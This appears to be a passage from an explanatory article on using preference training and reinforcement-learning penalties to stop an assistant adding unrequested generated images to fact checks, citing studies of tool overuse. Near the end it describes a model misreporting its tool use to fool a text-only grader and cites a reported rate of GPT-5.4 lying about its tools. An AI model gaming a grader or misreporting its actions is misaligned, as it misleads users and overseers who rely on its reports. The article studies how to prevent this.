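The rule would still exclude some useful drawings. An image generator might illustrate how an interceptor missile works more attractively than code can, and nobody is likely to mistake a cutaway diagram for a photograph of last night's attack. The assistant could generate the diagram on request but not add it to a fact check unprompted, so a user who wanted it would have to send another message.

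### What a label can repair

A label is a reasonable safeguard for a picture the user wanted. A requested storyboard is still usable with "AI-generated" written underneath, and the label may help anyone who sees it later. A caption is lost when someone saves only the picture, so a visible mark within the image is better, although people can crop it out.

A label on an unrequested image in a fact check can show readers that no camera recorded the scene. Experiments suggest that such labels weaken belief in misleading images, but they can also make people doubt true claims. A label also doesn't correct a wrong verdict or show which details came from a source.

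That problem is worst with the sharpened face. The label "AI-enhanced" suggests a clearer view of the suspect, but the generator may have made up the eyes, nose and mouth. Even with the more accurate label "facial features invented", people would still have a specific face to compare with their neighbours.

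## Training the behaviour down

Training can make a model rarely call the image generator in a fact check, even when the tool is available, whereas removing the generator leaves the model's tendency to call it unchanged. A developer can train the model on pairs of replies to prefer the better one, or have it write its own replies and penalise needless images. Nobody seems to have published an attempt at either method with an image generator, but researchers have tried both with Python interpreters and search engines.

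### Pairs of replies

Training on people's preferences used to take two stages. Developers fitted a reward model to predict which of two replies people would choose, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that one stage is enough. Their method, DPO, gives each pair of replies a loss and adjusts the model to reduce the average over all the pairs. The loss for one pair is

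$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p(w)}{p_0(w)} - \ln\frac{p(l)}{p_0(l)}\right]\right)$$

- $w$ is the preferred reply and $l$ the rejected one.
- $p(w)$ is the probability that the model in training gives reply $w$ to the conversation so far, including any photograph. $p_0(w)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
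- $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. A smaller value lets it move further.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly count more in each update.

Here are two pairs for the photograph of the Glasgow fire:

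| Request | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this Tel Aviv?" | "No, this is a fire near Glasgow Central", with a link to an earlier copy of the photograph | The same text and link, then a generated street in flames |
| "Make this a watercolour" | The watercolour | A description of how a watercolour might look |

In the photo-check pair, only the picture should differ. If the rejected reply also had a wrong verdict or a missing link, the model could reduce the loss by fixing those and go on generating pictures. When the text is identical and comes first, its probability cancels out, which leaves

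$$\beta\left[\ln\frac{p(\text{stop})}{p_0(\text{stop})} - \ln\frac{p(\text{call})}{p_0(\text{call})}\right]$$

Here "stop" means ending the reply after the text, and "call" means calling the generator instead. Suppose training reduces how often the model calls it at that point from 5% to 0.5%. The difference in brackets grows from 0 to 2.35. With $\beta$ = 0.05, the loss has fallen only to 0.64, so the pair still pushes the model away from the call.

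When a model generates images natively, the picture may make up most of the rejected reply. Cutting the reply off at the token that starts the image would focus the training on whether to draw rather than on what the drawing looks like.

The training data includes the watercolour pair because a model trained only on photo checks could reduce the loss by becoming less likely to generate images for any request. Both pairs use the same photograph, but calling the generator is right for the watercolour request and wrong for the photo check, so the model has to learn the difference from the request.

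The wording of the requests needs to vary too. If every fact check in the training data begins "Is this" and no request for artwork does, the model may learn to respond to the phrase instead of the purpose of the request. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shortcut like this. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, with a meaningless tag resembling a web index number before every factual question. The trained model's search rate on school maths problems was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it.

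With another cue, the shortcut appeared when at least 80% of the training examples containing the cue were factual questions, and almost disappeared at 70%. So a developer should include many artwork requests like "Is this sharp enough for a poster, or can you redraw it?" and fact checks like "Show me whether this is Tel Aviv".

### A penalty for needless images

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the replies it learns from. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has it answer the same request several times and scores each reply against the others:

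$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

$r_i$ is the reward for reply $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely.

Suppose the model answers the Tel Aviv question eight times. Every reply correctly says Glasgow, but two include an unrequested image. Under an outcome-only reward all eight earn 1, so every score is zero and there is no pressure to change. If each unrequested image costs 0.2, six replies earn 1 and two earn 0.8. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the scores are

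$$\frac{1 - 0.95}{0.087} \approx +0.58 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.8 - 0.95}{0.087} \approx -1.73$$

A penalty of 0.01 would give the same scores, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out its size. The penalty's size matters when replies also differ in correctness. Suppose two of the six plain replies wrongly say Tel Aviv and get zero reward. The correct plain replies then score +0.73, the correct ones with an image +0.24, and the wrong ones −1.70. Adding an image still lowers the score, but the gap between correct replies with and without one shrinks from 2.31 to 0.49.

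In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) identify this problem in agents that work with pictures. A mild penalty has little effect compared with differences in correctness, while a harsh one discourages tool calls the model needs. They therefore calculate two scores. The first compares all replies on correctness. The second compares only the correct replies, giving each a reward of $1/(T+1)$ for $T$ tool calls, and has 0.15 times the weight of the first. If only image calls count, the gap in the Glasgow example is 0.35 when all eight replies are correct and 0.32 when two are wrong, so the pressure against images hardly depends on the other replies.

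Yan and colleagues used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter model with tools for running code and searching for text and images. It used tools 2% of the time, compared with 98% under standard training, and was more accurate. On V\*Bench, a test of fine visual detail, it scored 91.1%, compared with 88.7%. But when the second score had a weight of 0.20 instead of 0.15, accuracy on that test fell to 87.4%.

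Their method compares tool use only among correct replies, so it adds no penalty for the most damaging kind of unrequested image, one that supports a wrong verdict. Grok's reply to Tal Hagin, for example, had a wrong verdict. The restriction is meant to avoid rewarding a model for quick but wrong answers. Discouraging the use of an image generator doesn't create that problem, because the tool can't help to establish what happened, so a developer can penalise unrequested images in every reply.

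### What happened in Zeng and colleagues' experiments

Zeng and colleagues tried both preference training and a penalty on models that could call a Python interpreter for maths, and also measured what happened without either. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 17,000 problems, rewarding only correct answers in the reinforcement learning stage. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 interpreter calls per problem during training.

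Each pair for preference training contained two solutions to the same school word problem, one with few tool calls, such as none or one, and one with far more. DPO on these pairs cut calls by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, which used tools heavily because of earlier reinforcement learning, but by only 22.7% in Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy rose by three percentage points in ReTool-32B and one point in Qwen3-8B.

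These averages come mostly from easy problems. ReTool-32B's calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 per problem on the school test, but only from 3.1 to 2.5 on the 2025 competition. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on the 2024 competition and rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on the 2025 one. Each competition had 30 problems, so these accuracy changes amount to two or three problems.

For the penalty, they started from models that had already had outcome-only training and deducted 0.05 per call from correct answers:

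| Model and test | Outcome-only reward: accuracy, calls | With penalty: accuracy, calls |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, school problems | 92.3%, 2.2 | 92.4%, 0.3 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 4.5 | 35.8%, 2.3 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3%, 8.6 | 24.2%, 2.5 |
| 32B, school problems | 94.1%, 0.5 | 94.9%, 0.1 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9%, 3.2 | 59.2%, 1.5 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 54.7%, 4.1 | 53.3%, 1.7 |

Averaged over the three tests, calls fell by 66.7% in the 7B model and 60.7% in the 32B model. Accuracy fell by about one point in the 7B model and rose slightly in the 32B model. The researchers used groups of 32 replies so that each group was more likely to contain a correct answer with few calls. It isn't clear that the group size mattered, because a separate comparison of groups of 8, 16 and 32 showed no consistent trend in calls and also varied how randomly the model sampled its replies.

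All of this concerns one tool and one subject, maths. A tool call sometimes helps with a maths problem, so the model has to learn when to make one. Fact checks are simpler to learn because an image call is almost never useful. But while software can check a maths answer, a person or another model has to judge whether the user wanted a picture.

No exact replication appears to have come out in 2026, but Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with search. They deducted 0.5 for every call that a small model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. On the tagged school problems, the search rate fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. They ran each condition only once, and they report the penalty's effect on maths problems, where searching was useless, but not on factual questions, where it helped. The penalty was also so harsh that a correct answer with two needless calls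 earned zero, the same as a wrong answer with none. A fact-checking assistant trained that way could learn to give as much weight to leaving out images as to getting the verdict right.

Work on multimodal agents, which handle pictures as well as text, suggests that training should reward what a tool call contributes. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied two agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, that write code to crop or otherwise process an image. At least one of two tool-free models also solved 96% of the problems that Thyme solved with tools, and 93% of those that DeepEyesV2 did. In the cases where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, only it was right in 9.3%, and only the tool-free version was right in 9.4%. Asked what a glove in a photograph was made of, one agent wrote code that just displayed the photograph again.

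### A fault too rare to learn from

The models in these experiments called tools often, so nearly every group of replies gave the training something to work with. If unrequested images are as rare as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.4, about 35 per 100,000 replies, the chance that a group of eight contains one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00035)^8 \approx 0.3\%$$

In the other 99.7% of groups, the penalty never applies. Yang and colleagues used 15,360 replies in each training run, and a run of that size would contain about five unrequested images. Many prompts in tool training already produce no learning signal for other reasons, as Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*.

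The training therefore has to concentrate on conversations that tend to produce unrequested images. If a request leads to one 5% of the time, about a third of groups will contain one, and at 20%, 83% will. Tool-call logs can supply real cases. Developers could also try vague questions such as "Is this real?", fact checks with a long description of the scene, and fact checks that follow a request for artwork.

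OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar approach. The company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed, then built new tests from those failures. It found that doing better on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in deployment. This is encouraging, although the failures were unwanted actions by an agent rather than unrequested images.

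Preference training has an advantage with rare faults because a developer can create a rejected reply by adding an image call to a plain answer, instead of waiting for the model to produce a bad one. However, Rafailov and colleagues drew both the preferred and rejected replies from the model itself, and an edited reply may not resemble those in which the model actually calls the generator.

Reinforcement learning can create the contrast too. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) describes a method that encourages a multimodal model to try answering both with and without tools. For images, a developer might force a generator call in some of each group's replies, provided the training method allows for replies that were partly forced.

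A model that behaves well on requests that tend to provoke unrequested images still needs to be tested on ordinary ones. Williams and colleagues suggest estimating the rate of very rare faults by oversampling conversations likely to trigger them, then correcting for the oversampling. With a plain random sample, confirming a tenfold fall from 35 to 3.5 per 100,000 would take about 86,000 replies with no unrequested images.

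### Suppressing too much

A penalty on tool calls can also suppress calls that the model needs. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model with an existing reward for making fewer calls. After 300 steps, the model had almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt, although its tasks depended on finding information. Once no reply in a group includes a call, the penalty is the same for all of them and gives the model no incentive to start using tools again. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties are particularly risky early in training, when a model may learn to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

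Ye and colleagues prevented the collapse by setting a budget of calls for each task before training, penalising the model for evidence it failed to gather, and adding a successful example to every group. This worked at all three model sizes they tried, but the 9-billion-parameter model still lost accuracy on four tests outside its training. On one of them, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at the setting meant to save the most calls.

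In a fact check, the developer wants the assistant to stop generating images completely. But a penalty on every tool call would also discourage searches, and the assistant might answer from memory without a source. The penalty should therefore apply only to image generation, and the reward can include a deduction for a verdict without evidence.

The training needs to include requests like the watercolour one so that the model keeps producing artwork when users ask for it. If six of eight replies include the watercolour and earn 1, and two offer only text and earn 0, the scores are again +0.58 and −1.73, but this time the text-only replies get the negative score. Developers could run the matched test during training and stop if the model starts withholding requested artwork more often.

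### Graders that reward the look of restraint

Yang and colleagues told their grader to treat a tool call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, and to count double-checking as unnecessary. That instruction would harm fact-checking, where a second search may find the source that settles the question. A grader for images should instead judge them by what the user asked for, and should not grade searches.

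A grader that reads only the text of a reply may reward the appearance of restraint. The model could learn to write "I haven't used any AI-generated images" whether or not that is true, or to describe a generated scene as a photograph it found. This is a realistic concern, because Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in 206.8 of every 100,000 replies, up from 65.0 for GPT-5.2. The grader therefore needs both the tool-call log and the reply as the user would see it.

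The penalty, like a restriction on the tool, has to cover image editing. It should also cover code, which the model might use to draw the burning street. The reward should give no credit for saying that an answer contains no generated images, since an answer about the Glasgow fire doesn't need to mention them.
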